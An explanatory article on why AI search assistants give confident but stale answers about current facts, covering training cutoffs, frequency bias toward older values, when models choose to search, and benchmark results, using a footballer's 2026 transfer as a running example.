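# Why AI search assistants give confident but wrong answers about current facts

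## What search assistants do when asked about a current fact

A search assistant is a chat product in which a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, can search the web before it answers. As of December 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all do this, which lets them answer questions about events after their training. Even so, they sometimes present a footballer's former club, last season's roster or an expired price as current, with the same confidence as settled facts.

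These mistakes concern time-sensitive facts, meaning facts that change over time. One example is the answer to "Which club does Anthony Gordon play for?" Gordon, an English winger, joined Newcastle United on 29 January 2023. On 29 May 2026 he signed for Barcelona, on a contract that began on 1 July. In December 2026 the right answer is Barcelona, and the most likely wrong answer is Newcastle United.

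### From the question to the cited answer

The companies that build search assistants describe a similar sequence of steps. Google, for example, says its Gemini models receive the prompt, decide whether a search could improve the answer, write one or more queries, process the results and return an answer based on them.

The model first has to interpret the question. "Does play" refers to the present, so the model needs today's date. It also needs to identify the right person, since another Anthony Gordon, a quarterback from California, belonged to three American football teams between 2020 and 2022. A mistake about either produces a true statement about the wrong year or the wrong man.

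The model then decides whether to search or to answer from stored knowledge, which is whatever it can state from its trained weights (the numbers that training has adjusted) without searching. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, as it stood in November 2026, lists the requests that lead Claude to search, including those about recent events, current prices and scores, and details about people, organisations or products that might have changed. Claude answers directly when asked for established facts, mathematics or creative writing. OpenAI's current interface also leaves the choice to the model, although the search model in its older interface always searches first. Gordon's club is clearly something to look up, but a model that treats it as settled will answer "Newcastle United" at this point, and no later step can correct it.

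If the model searches, it writes the query itself. When ChatGPT passes a question to an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the user's words into one or more targeted queries, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. A query such as "Anthony Gordon Newcastle winger" would include his old club and so favour old pages.

The search returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and usually a snippet, which is a few lines from the page. Anthropic's tool adds the date the site last changed. Even a recent result can be hard to interpret. For example, Donnohue's (2026) FourFourTwo article about an exchange between Gordon and Barcelona's coach is titled *Barcelona touchline bust-up shows Newcastle United got the better end*. The headline names both clubs, and a model has to infer which one employs Gordon. Some snippets come from old pages or break off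 before the words that would answer the question. The search may also use cached pages instead of live ones, because developers can restrict OpenAI's tool to them. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes code that filters the results before it reads them, which saves space but can remove the useful page.

An assistant can run a search without opening any of the pages it finds. OpenAI's tool treats searching, opening a page and finding a passage within it as separate actions, and only OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can do more than search. Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three searches, while research that compares several things takes ten or more. A model that reads only the search snippets will miss a transfer date that appears only in the body of the article.

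The model writes an answer from the question, the retrieved text and its stored knowledge. These can conflict, and the answer may give the old club even when the retrieved text contains the new one.

The citations come last. OpenAI's inline links show only the most relevant references, while a separate, longer list includes every address the model consulted and sometimes live feeds of sports, weather and financial data. The link beside "Newcastle United" may lead to a page that contradicts that answer. OpenAI warns users that results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect", and advises them to open the source and check its date.

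### Stale answers and other wrong answers

Each value of a time-sensitive fact has a period of validity, the time during which it is true. *PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024), a test made up of questions about the present, uses facts with five parts: a subject, a relation, an object, a start time and an end time. In this format, Gordon's time at Newcastle United is written as (Gordon, plays for, Newcastle United, 29 January 2023, 30 June 2026). His entry for Barcelona starts on 1 July 2026 and has no end time yet. Answering a question about the present means finding the entry whose period includes today.

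The date Anthony Gordon started playing for Barcelona depends on what the person asking means by "play for". For seven weeks he was under contract but could not yet appear in a league match. On 20 August 2026, *Barcelona insist no Anthony Gordon concerns as new signings await LaLiga registration* (Bailey, 2026) reported that the club had yet to register him with the Spanish league. He made his official debut three days later.

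A model's training cutoff is the date its training text ends. The Gordon example comes from *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026). The latest reported cutoff among the models in that paper is 16 February 2026, more than three months before the signing. A model with that cutoff could have learned about Newcastle from its training text, but not about the move.

"Newcastle United", given in December 2026, is a stale answer, meaning that it was once true but no longer is. An invented answer is one that neither the model's training text nor any retrieved page supplied, such as a club that sounds plausible. A third kind of answer was never true but arises because the assistant misread a source or relied on a bad one. For example, a gossip column might link Gordon with a third club, and the assistant might then report a completed transfer.

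An answer can also be right for the wrong date. "Barcelona" is the wrong answer to "Which club did Gordon play for in March 2026?", and it was a premature answer to the same question in the present tense on 10 June 2026, when he had signed but his contract had not begun. The most common mismatch is a stale answer, which gives a past value in response to a question about the present.

Meem and colleagues show the difference between outdated and false answers with older models, released between 2020 and 2023. They asked five of them, "Which team does Cristiano Ronaldo play for currently?" The models answered Real Madrid, Juventus or Manchester United, all clubs that Ronaldo had left by the end of 2023. Asked for the head coach of Ronaldo's current team, three models named men who had coached those clubs. Llama-2-7B named a club, Juventus, and Falcon-7B named a striker, Zlatan Ibrahimović. The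 researchers marked the last two answers as false and the others as out of date. Newer evidence is the obvious remedy for an outdated answer, but it is less clear that it would help a model that names a club when asked for a coach.

### How often answers change

Staleness matters more for facts that change quickly. *FRESHLLMS* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions for testing models' current knowledge, divided equally into four types.

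| Type | When the answer changes | Example from FreshQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? |
| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? |
| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently? |
| False-premise | The question rests on an error, which the answer must point out | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? (He was not allowed to play.) |

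A question can move from one type to another. Vu and colleagues give the example of how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse, which was a false-premise question when they wrote it but would become fast-changing if Musk remarried. Gordon's transfer caused the opposite change. "How many league goals has Gordon scored for Newcastle this season?" was a fast-changing question in the spring of 2026 but has had a false premise since the new season began. Even the answer to a question classed as never-changing can change. One such question asks whether Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family has entered the public domain in the United States, and the answer changed from no to yes in 2023.

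Vu and colleagues had to update the answers by hand, so they left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. This rule allows questions about most rosters but excludes those about many online prices.

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) replaces the four types with twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never", based on how long an answer is expected to last before it first changes. The paper calls a question stationary if it stays in the same class whenever someone asks it, and non-stationary if its class depends on circumstances. For example, the answer to "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" can change by the hour during the Games but doesn't change between them. Of the paper's 4,031 questions, 1,121 are non-stationary.

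These labels are estimates, because nobody tracked when the answers actually changed. The researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B thirteen times per question and used the most common class. For stationarity, they took a vote across three newer models and checked it against the spread of the thirteen replies. When six graduate students labelled a sample of 240 questions, their majority view matched the class exactly in 76% of cases and the stationarity label in 78%.

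Piryani and colleagues tested six open models, all well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, and found that they struggled to guess the class from the question alone. The best, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class 52% of the time. For non-stationary questions, the team gave it two contexts that called for different classes, and it got both right in only 15% of cases. A model that misjudges how quickly a fact changes has a poor basis for deciding whether to look it up.

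### The odds that an old record still holds

A little arithmetic turns rates of change into odds. Suppose a value changes at an average rate r, and that a change is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. In a very short interval dt the chance of a change is r × dt. If P(t) is the probability that a record of age t is still current, then P shrinks by the fraction r × dt in each such interval, so dP/dt = −rP. A new record is certainly current, P(0) = 1, and the solution is

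P(t) = e^(−rt)

A player who changes clubs every three years on average has r = 1/3 per year. A record of that player's club is still right after one year with probability e^(−1/3), or about 0.72. A week-old record of a price that changes every three days on average is right with probability e^(−7/3), or about 0.10. The same formula applies to a model's stored knowledge. If its information on such players' clubs was correct at a cutoff of 16 February 2026, about 77% would still be correct on 5 December.

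Whole rosters go out of date much faster than single entries. If each player in a squad of 25 moves every three years on average, independently of the others, the squad loses players at a rate of 25/3 per year. The chance that nobody on a month-old list has left is then e^(−25/36), almost exactly one half.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that change is equally likely at every moment. European clubs register most new players in the summer and January transfer windows. If a player who moves every three years does so only in a window, and every window is equally likely, the chance of a move is one in six per window. Under these assumptions, a squad list from early September is as accurate at Christmas as when it was compiled, though the formula would give each entry only about a 0.90 probability of still being correct. After the January window, the actual probability drops in one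 step to 0.83. In summer the formula overestimates accuracy instead. It gives a day-old record a probability above 0.99, but a record of Gordon's club from 30 June 2026 was wrong the next morning.

The age of a page also doesn't show whether a sale is still on. If a discount ends at midnight on Sunday, an assistant can safely quote it all weekend but will be wrong on Monday, so the shopper needs the end date from the page.

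Measured changes depart from the formula in two further ways. First, some answers change much more often than others. In *LiveSearch* (2026), a test built from financial questions with live answers, 76 of 109 answers changed at least once between 14 and 16 September 2026. From the first day to the second, 67 changed, and from the second to the third, 69 did. If all the answers changed at the same rate, about 15 should have stayed the same throughout, but 33 did. The answers to all 18 questions on US share-price data changed, while answers about macroeconomic rates barely changed. A single average r is therefore a poor guide to any one question in the set. Second, four of the answers that changed had returned to their first value by the third day, so an out-of-date record can become correct again without anyone updating it.

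## Why the model's own knowledge is out of date

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word of existing text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the model's weights to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. The model learns that Anthony Gordon plays for Newcastle United as a tendency to continue sentences about him with "Newcastle", not as a record that someone could later find and correct. Match reports and squad lists in the training text strengthen this tendency. When training ends, the weights stay fixed until the company trains the model again.

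### Why the older club has the advantage

Consider a player who spent three years at one club and moved to another six weeks before the training cutoff. Suppose the training text has n_old sentences that name the old club as the player's club and n_new that name the new one. If the model gives the old club probability p and the new club 1 − p, its training loss (the penalty for poor predictions) on those sentences is

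L(p) = −n_old ln p − n_new ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = n_old / (n_old + n_new), so training pushes the model towards the proportions in the text. If journalists write about the player at a steady rate, the old club has 156 weeks of coverage and the new club has 6, so p = 156/162, or about 0.96. A transfer attracts extra coverage, but even at ten times the usual rate for those six weeks, p is still about 0.72, and it falls to 0.5 only at 26 times the usual rate.

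Real sentences also contain dates and other clues, so a model can learn to associate "in 2024" with one club and "in 2026" with another. A question in the present tense has no such clue, so the answer depends mostly on which club appears more often in the text, and that is the old one.

It is less certain how much this explains real errors. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, treat it as a hypothesis that they could test only indirectly. They collected 8,746 successions, including changes of head coach, chief executive and head of state, and examined four small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the cases in which a model gave the newer name a reasonably high probability when the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these cases, depending on the model, the model favoured the newer name when the question included a date but the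 former holder when it did not. For the three larger models, such conflicts were most common for successions in 2020 and 2021. Llama 3.1, whose cutoff is later, also had a substantial rate for 2022 to 2024. This pattern fits the hypothesis that models favour former holders because less text has accumulated about their successors, but the researchers did not count how often the names appeared in the training data.

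### Stated and effective cutoffs

Companies usually publish a single cutoff date, but Anthropic gives two for Claude. Claude's knowledge is most complete and reliable up to the first date, and its training text ends at the second, later one. *Here's the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things wrong* (Hart, 2026) lists the dates for the main assistants as of June 2026.

| Assistant | Cutoff, as of June 2026 |
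|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 1 December 2025 |
| Claude | End of January 2026 (reliable knowledge) |
| Gemini | Early 2026 (no strict date) |

All of these dates fall before Gordon signed for Barcelona on 29 May. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so the first row no longer describes its newest model.

Most of a model's training text is older than its stated cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) therefore defined the effective cutoff for each source of training text, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts a text, so the month with the lowest value is the effective cutoff.

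The largest gap was in the RedPajama models. Their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the version they matched best was from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes:

- The developers had added large collections of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. A collection from 2023 still contains many pages written years before, including old copies of Wikipedia articles. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the RedPajama data came from versions older than 2023.
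- Developers try to remove duplicate documents, but their software often missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Old versions could therefore appear many times, while the newest usually appeared once.

One comparison supports the idea that the number of copies matters. The developers of the Pile, another training collection, deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it matched that month closely. When one of these models, Pythia, was trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed, its effective cutoff was earlier. This is better evidence for the effect of repetition than the successions are, although it concerns the wording of whole pages, not single facts.

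The gap between a model's effective and stated cutoffs depends on the kind of text. The two agreed for New York Times articles, which the newspaper seldom revises after publication. A web page listing a club's squad is more like a Wikipedia article, because someone revises it repeatedly and old copies survive elsewhere. The models in this study date from 2021 to 2024, and developers may have improved their filtering since.

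Tests of newer models also found that the limit of a model's knowledge varies by subject. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found a fairly sharp limit for Grok-4, which performed well on events from the start of 2021 to late 2024, then did worse on later events as it refused to answer more often. But when *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 on medical guidelines, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. A model may therefore know about a famous transfer from the month before its cutoff but still give last season's squad for a smaller club.

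### When the newer value was in the training text

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou and colleagues, 2021) trained models on text up to a fixed date and tested them on later text. The later the text, the worse their predictions were. Larger models had the same problem, though continued training on new text reduced it. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) checked the answers of 24 models against Wikidata, a public database that volunteers keep up to date. This avoids a flaw in fixed tests, whose answer keys also go out of date.

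Neither design separates facts that a model never learned from facts that it learned but doesn't use. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, addressed this with a test called evolveQA. They wrote 922 questions whose answers had changed over time, based on dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and World Health Organization reports of disease outbreaks. For each of 12 models, the correct answer was the latest one published before that model's own cutoff, so a model could not be wrong merely because a change came after its cutoff. A control set covered facts from the same sources that had not changed.

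The models correctly answered 12% to 51% of the open-ended questions about changed facts, depending on the model and subject. GPT-5-mini, the strongest overall, scored 30% on Amazon's services, compared with 55% on the controls. Outdated answers made up 23% to 54% of all open-ended answers and were more common than answers that had never been right. When the researchers turned the questions that had produced outdated answers into multiple-choice ones, the models picked the current answer 32% to 45% of the time. Some of those choices must have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that a model can often pick out a newer value that it doesn't produce unprompted. All 12 models had cutoffs between August 2023 and August 2024, well behind those of current models.

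*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found the same problem in much newer models. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the province of thousands of communes and city wards. The researchers asked 67 models, without search, which province old addresses belonged to. At least 20 models knew about the reform, in that they named the new province for at least half of the test addresses when the question mentioned the reform. When the question gave no hint of it, 14 of those 20, including GPT-6, gave only the new province in at most 11% of cases.

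Without a hint, the best scores were 55% for Muse-Glimmer-30B, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding just the month and year to the question raised six models' scores to 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 2% on the strict measure, but in 70% of cases it gave the old province and then mentioned the change, which is far more useful than the old name alone.

The questions included addresses with districts that no longer exist, so a model could reasonably assume they were about the old map. Phan and Nguyen tested this by asking about wards under their new names. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then usually gave the new province first, so the wording of the original questions explains much of these two models' earlier results. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

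An outdated answer is harder to excuse when the question names no old club, as in "Which club does Gordon play for?" In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The right answer was Luis Enrique, who became coach after the model's cutoff of September 2022. But the model named Thomas Tuchel, who had left even before that cutoff.

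### Why a model does not know today's date

A model's weights are fixed, so they can't supply the current date. Unless the input includes the date, the model can only estimate it from training, and the estimate tends to fall some time before the cutoff. Search assistants usually get the date from hidden instructions that the company or its software adds to each conversation. Muse-Glimmer's instructions include a standard block of text that gives both its cutoff and the current date. When Phan and Nguyen removed the block, the model's score on the old addresses fell from 55% to 9%.

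Models don't always use the date they are given. Nakshatri and colleagues found that adding it to the prompt generally didn't help. Phan and Nguyen put the date in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's question) and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. For 10 of 12 models that knew about the reform, 68% to 100% of answers still gave only the old province. With reasoning on, GPT-6 still gave only the old province in at least 70% of cases, although Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 90%.

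The position and wording of the date made a large difference. With reasoning on, seven of eight models never answered with only the old province when the question began with "As of" and the month and year. One possible reason is that a date in the question specifies which period the answer must cover, while a date in the instructions only describes the present. Giving models a tool that reports the date helped little. Without reasoning or an instruction to use the tool, five of six models never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of questions and gave the old province each time. These date tests used single runs on 80 addresses, so small differences between models mean little.

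### Do errors run in only one direction?

If old text influences models more than new text does, they should miss real changes far more often than they invent false ones. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports this pattern. The site covers search marketing, and the article uses the results to advise companies on how to spend their budgets. Its writer chose the questions, ran them in early July 2026 and scored the answers alone, and calls the counts "directional, not lab-grade".

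The test put 50 questions to 15 consumer assistants in their default settings, in German and English. Forty-four questions were about facts that had recently changed, and six were controls about facts that had not. The assistants made no errors in 195 answers to the controls. One control was about a rise in Germany's broadcasting fee that an official commission had recommended but that never took effect. The assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers to the questions about changed facts. For example, Mistral gave €49 as the 2026 price of the Deutschlandticket, a monthly public transport pass, but the price had risen to €58 in 2025 and €63 in 2026.

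The assistants made errors in 242 of 1,320 answers about changed facts, or about 18%. The article's figure is 16% because its total of 1,500 includes 180 answers to control questions. Claude had no errors in its 100 scored answers, while ChatGPT had 8, Gemini had 16 and Copilot had 52.

None of the 195 control answers invented a change, but they concern only six facts, so this is much weaker evidence than 195 independent answers would be. If all 195 were independent, a true error rate above about 1.5% would have less than a 5% chance of producing no errors. If only the six facts count as independent, the same calculation rules out only rates above about 39%. The controls were also well-known facts, such as the US minimum wage and the host city of the 2028 Olympics. Not all of the 242 errors were old values. For example, Perplexity gave a German tax allowance of €12,816, which matches neither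 the 2025 nor the 2026 figure.

Elbadry and colleagues asked six small open models, with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and company owners. On facts that had changed since the cutoff, 850 wrong answers named a former holder, while 2,139 matched nobody in the recorded history. Some of the unmatched names may come from gaps in the records or spelling variants, but the difference is large, and it goes against the claim that errors on changed facts are nearly always old values. A model can give an outdated answer only if it learned the old value. For the coach of a small club, a small model often hasn't learned it and gives some other name.

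Some models also invent changes when the question suggests that something has changed. Phan and Nguyen's controls were Vietnamese wards that had stayed in the same province. Adding a date to the question or mentioning the reform led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to place some of these wards in a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy by 18 to 21 percentage points. The accuracy of GPT-6 and most of the Claude models hardly changed. On a harder set of questions about wards and provinces that had not changed, mentioning the reform cut Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy from 99% to 33%.

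The pattern holds fairly well for large models answering plain questions about prominent facts, but it is not a general rule. It also makes stale answers harder to correct, since a prompt that warns a model about recent transfers could make it say that players have changed teams when they haven't.

### Why retraining and editing do not keep up

Training a large model takes weeks or months and a lot of computing power, so companies do it in batches, as Hart explains. GPT-5.5 was still OpenAI's main model in late June 2026, but its cutoff came before the January transfer window opened. Retraining can't keep up with prices. If a price changes every three days on average, then even if a company could retrain and release a model in four weeks, the chance that the price in its training text was still current would be e^(−28/3), or less than one in 10,000.

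Updating only the changed facts could be cheaper. Researchers have tried continued training on recent text and "editing", which alters selected weights to replace one fact. The number of changes is a problem for both methods. *WikiFactDiff* (2024) found 327,000 factual updates in Wikidata between 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023, or about 417 a day. When *Carpe Diem* (2023) tested continued training on successive versions of Wikipedia, the models lost some knowledge that was still valid, kept outdated facts and failed to learn the new ones. Those models were of a much older kind, and later methods may do better.

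One event can also change many facts, and a model that learns of the event doesn't necessarily update them all. A transfer, for example, changes two squad lists as well as the player's club. Phan and Nguyen found that GPT-6 could name the new province for each of the 29 former provinces that had merged into a province with a different name. For renamed wards, it gave the new name in only 40% of cases, even when the question mentioned the reform.

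More fundamentally, editing requires someone to identify the outdated facts first. Anyone with a reliable list of current players or prices can put it directly into the text the model reads, so they have little reason to change the weights.

### From the cutoff to the wrong answer

The common explanation for stale answers is that the model has a training cutoff. Written out in full, the argument needs more than that:

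1. The model's training text ends at a cutoff.
2. The fact changed after the cutoff.
3. The model's stored knowledge therefore contains the old value but not the new one.
4. The model treats the last value it learned as the present value.
5. The assistant answers from stored knowledge.
6. The assistant therefore gives the old value.

The first three statements are true for Gordon and the models of June 2026, and they explain why the wrong answer is "Newcastle United" and not some other club. But a model can also give a stale answer when the change came before its cutoff, as the Vietnamese provinces and the cloud services show. In those cases, the greater quantity of older text is a better explanation, though still unproven.

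A model with a training cutoff doesn't have to treat its last known value as current. It could reply that its information ends in January 2026 and that Gordon may have moved since. Grok-4 refused to answer questions about events after late 2024, which shows that a model can decline when a question goes beyond its training.

The fifth statement is true by default for a model without search, but for a search assistant it is the part that most needs explaining, because by June 2026 a single query would have found reports of Gordon's move. Search Engine World concluded that the assistants that visibly searched for every question stayed current, while those that relied on stored knowledge did not. However, Copilot also visibly ran searches and still had the most errors. Neither a failure to search nor the training cutoff alone explains all 52 of its wrong answers.

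## When the assistant decides to search and when it does not

A search can correct an outdated answer only if the assistant runs it. In most products, the model or the software around it decides for each question whether to search.

### Who makes the decision

The company behind an assistant gives the model a description of the search tool and instructions on when to use it. For each question, the model either writes a search request, which the software carries out, or starts writing its answer. Some companies also use a router, which sorts incoming questions and chooses the tools and computing power for each one. According to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a Tow Center for Digital Journalism article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, routers rely on signals in the question and its context, but companies don't disclose how the routers work.

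Models differ greatly in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations to four models released between February and May 2026, using their developer interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. ChatGPT had searched on half of the prompts in the original conversations, so GPT-5.3-chat answered at least 360 of those without searching.

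The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model. They took the search instructions of three OpenAI models from unofficially published copies and tested each model with each set. The table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts led to a search.

| Whose instructions | Searches by GPT-5.3-chat | Searches by GPT-4.1-mini | Searches by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
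| GPT-5.3-chat's | 140 | 407 | 478 |
| GPT-4.1-mini's | 145 | 417 | 640 |
| o4-mini's | 169 | 440 | 634 |

The instructions for o4-mini tell it to search too much rather than too little. Replacing them with GPT-5.3-chat's instructions cut its searches by a quarter. But when both models had the same instructions, o4-mini still searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, regardless of which set they used. The model therefore affects the search rate more than the instructions do, which limits how much a company can change the rate by rewriting them.

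### Why assistants do not search every time

Live search uses a lot of computing resources and makes the user wait, as CJR explains. But a single search is cheap. OpenAI and Anthropic both charged developers $10 per 1,000 searches. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), whose current version reports tests from August 2026, used that price to calculate costs.

Whether a search is worth one cent depends on how likely the stored answer is to be right. Suppose that a search costs c and always finds the current value, that stored knowledge is right with probability P, and that a wrong answer does harm worth h. Searching pays when

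(1 − P) × h > c

In the earlier example of players' clubs, P had fallen to about 0.77 by early December. At that value, a search is worth its price if a wrong answer would do more than about four cents of harm. For a fact that never changes and that the model knows well, P is close to 1 and the search is wasted.

Irrelevant or misleading results are another reason not to search. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions had no answer because they were about the future, were too vague or rested on a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Search raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the models correctly declined or pointed out the problem 47.7% of the time with search,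 down from 54.7% without it. Search also doubled the computation used per correct response.

By these figures, searching still raises the overall score unless about two thirds or more of the questions are unanswerable. If a share u of the questions is unanswerable, search changes the score by 13.3(1 − u) − 7.0u percentage points, which falls to zero when u is about 0.66. However, the models searched a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025, and the live web may contain more misleading material.

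Kale's results also suggest that searching corrects far more answers than it makes wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of 783 questions about fixed facts. Compared with its answers when search was off, 295 changed from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong. (Kale's counts for the other three models don't quite match their reported accuracy.) Amani and colleagues found a less consistent benefit when they compared each model's responses with and without search on the prompts it had chosen to search on. Search raised the factual accuracy of three models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched most, scored 3.29 out of 5 with search and 3.41 without. That small difference is weak evidence that search made its answers less accurate, because another language model gave the scores, and in a check of 30 responses its factual score was within one point of the typical human score only 67% of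 the time.

Searching adds cost, delay and noise, which are good reasons to skip it for a sum or the capital of France but weak ones for a roster or a price, where the stored answer is often useless.

### Which cues trigger a search

The unofficially published instructions for GPT-5.3-chat tell the model to search on subjects including news, weather, prices and sports, and on anything else that may have changed. But the model relies on its stored knowledge to recognise these questions, and that knowledge may be out of date.

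The subject of a question strongly affects whether an assistant searches. Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Questions about travel, weather, shopping and events led to searches most often, and those about programming, mathematics and language least often. Over the whole period, ChatGPT ran searches for about 6% of messages, although the share rose over time on all four platforms. Models that reason before answering also searched more than those that don't.

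Wording matters too, as Pathirage and Srijomkwan found in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (October 2026). They tested five products on 400 multiple-choice questions, each with a "not enough information" option. Half the questions were about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the researchers believed was after all the models' training cutoffs. One asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in Delhi. The other half tested general knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. A good assistant would search for the news questions and answer the general ones directly.

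About 58% of the news questions contained a time word, such as "recent", "latest" or a year. The table shows how often three of the products searched.

| Product | General knowledge | All news questions | News, with a time word | News, without a time word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

Mistral Small was right on 38 of the 39 news questions for which it searched. It didn't search for the other 152, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information", although a search might have supplied what was missing. This suggests that detecting a gap in knowledge and searching to fill it are separate abilities, though declining to answer is only a rough sign that a model has detected a gap.

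Pathirage and Srijomkwan also scored each product on the news questions. A search followed by a correct answer earned +1, and an unsuccessful search earned 0. Failing to search earned −1, or 0 if the product still answered correctly for the right reason. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.83 on questions with a time word and 0.58 on those without. Grok 4 Fast averaged 0.85 and 0.57. These drops are larger than the drops in search rate, partly because one missed search can turn a +1 into a −1.

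Time words can't be the only cue for searching. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on around 80% of the news questions without a time word but only 1% of the general-knowledge questions, all but one of which also lacked time words. Unfamiliar details in the news questions may be another cue. The study also didn't test the same question with and without a time word, so differences in subject or difficulty may explain part of the difference in search rates between questions with time words and those without.

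The study has other weaknesses:

- The search records for two of the five products were unusable. The software marked every Gemini 2.5 Flash response as a search, and the researchers could not verify the record for Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- The products received different prompts. The researchers meant to tell all of them to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received this instruction, and Grok 4 Fast received it with a stray sentence about invoices. The instruction could have made models more sensitive to time words, although GPT-5 mini showed the same pattern without it.
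- Each product answered each question once, and some of the answer keys were wrong.
- The models were small or fast versions from 2024 and 2025, well behind the best of December 2026, and none of the questions came from sports news.

### "Who is the Lakers' point guard?"

This question asks which player runs the offense for the Los Angeles Lakers, a basketball team. It has no time word such as "now", so only "is" shows that the user wants the current player. An assistant that behaved like GPT-5 mini or Grok 4 Fast would answer about one in five such questions from stored knowledge.

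If the position changes hands as often as players change clubs in the earlier example, the model's stored answer has a 23% chance of being out of date by early December. The chance that the assistant doesn't search and gives an old name is 0.20 × 0.23, or about 1 in 20. If the user adds "as of December 2026" and the search rate rises to 98% or 99%, that chance falls to about 1 in 300.

This is only a rough guide, and the real risk could be higher or lower. The news questions asked for details that were probably not in the models' training data, so the models often had no stored answer to give. A model asked about the Lakers has a stored name to give, which may make it less likely to search. But sport is on the published list of subjects to search for, and assistants have been searching more over time.

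### When the model already has an old answer

Kale's test covers questions for which a model has probably learned an answer that is now outdated. The 783 questions about fixed facts each specify a date, as in "Who was the CEO of Company X in 2021?" Kale rewrote suitable ones to be about the present and kept the 288 whose answers had changed after the models' training cutoffs. Many of the new versions include "currently" or "as of now", so the test doesn't show what happens when a question about a changed fact has no time word.

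Four models answered the questions between 15 and 20 August 2026, with at most two searches each. On the fixed facts, search raised the four models' accuracy from 41–76% to 75–91%. The changed facts were harder. Kale also tried an outside pipeline that searched Google for every question, took the top two results and had the same model summarise their titles and snippets. The model then answered using this summary, with its own search tool turned off.

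| Model | Searched on changed facts | Accuracy with its own search | Accuracy with the outside pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Whenever a model answered one of these questions without searching, it was wrong. But missed searches explain only part of the gap between the last two columns, because the models failed to search on 6% to 12.5% of the questions, while the gap is 19 to 25 percentage points.

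Some of the missing searches would also have failed. GPT-5-mini was right on about 78% of the questions where it searched (68.4 divided by 87.5). If it had searched on the rest with the same success, its overall accuracy would also have been about 78%, still 10 points below the pipeline. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have risen from 66% to about 71%, still almost 18 points below the pipeline. Most of the remaining errors came after the decision to search, mainly from poor queries and poor sources.

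The comparison shows that the current answers were available on the web, and that these models could usually give them after reading a short summary of two results. It can't show how much the compulsory search contributed, because the pipeline also used a different search engine and added a summarising step. The choice of questions may also have favoured the pipeline, because Kale kept questions that a single web search could answer, and the people who checked them were allowed to use Google.

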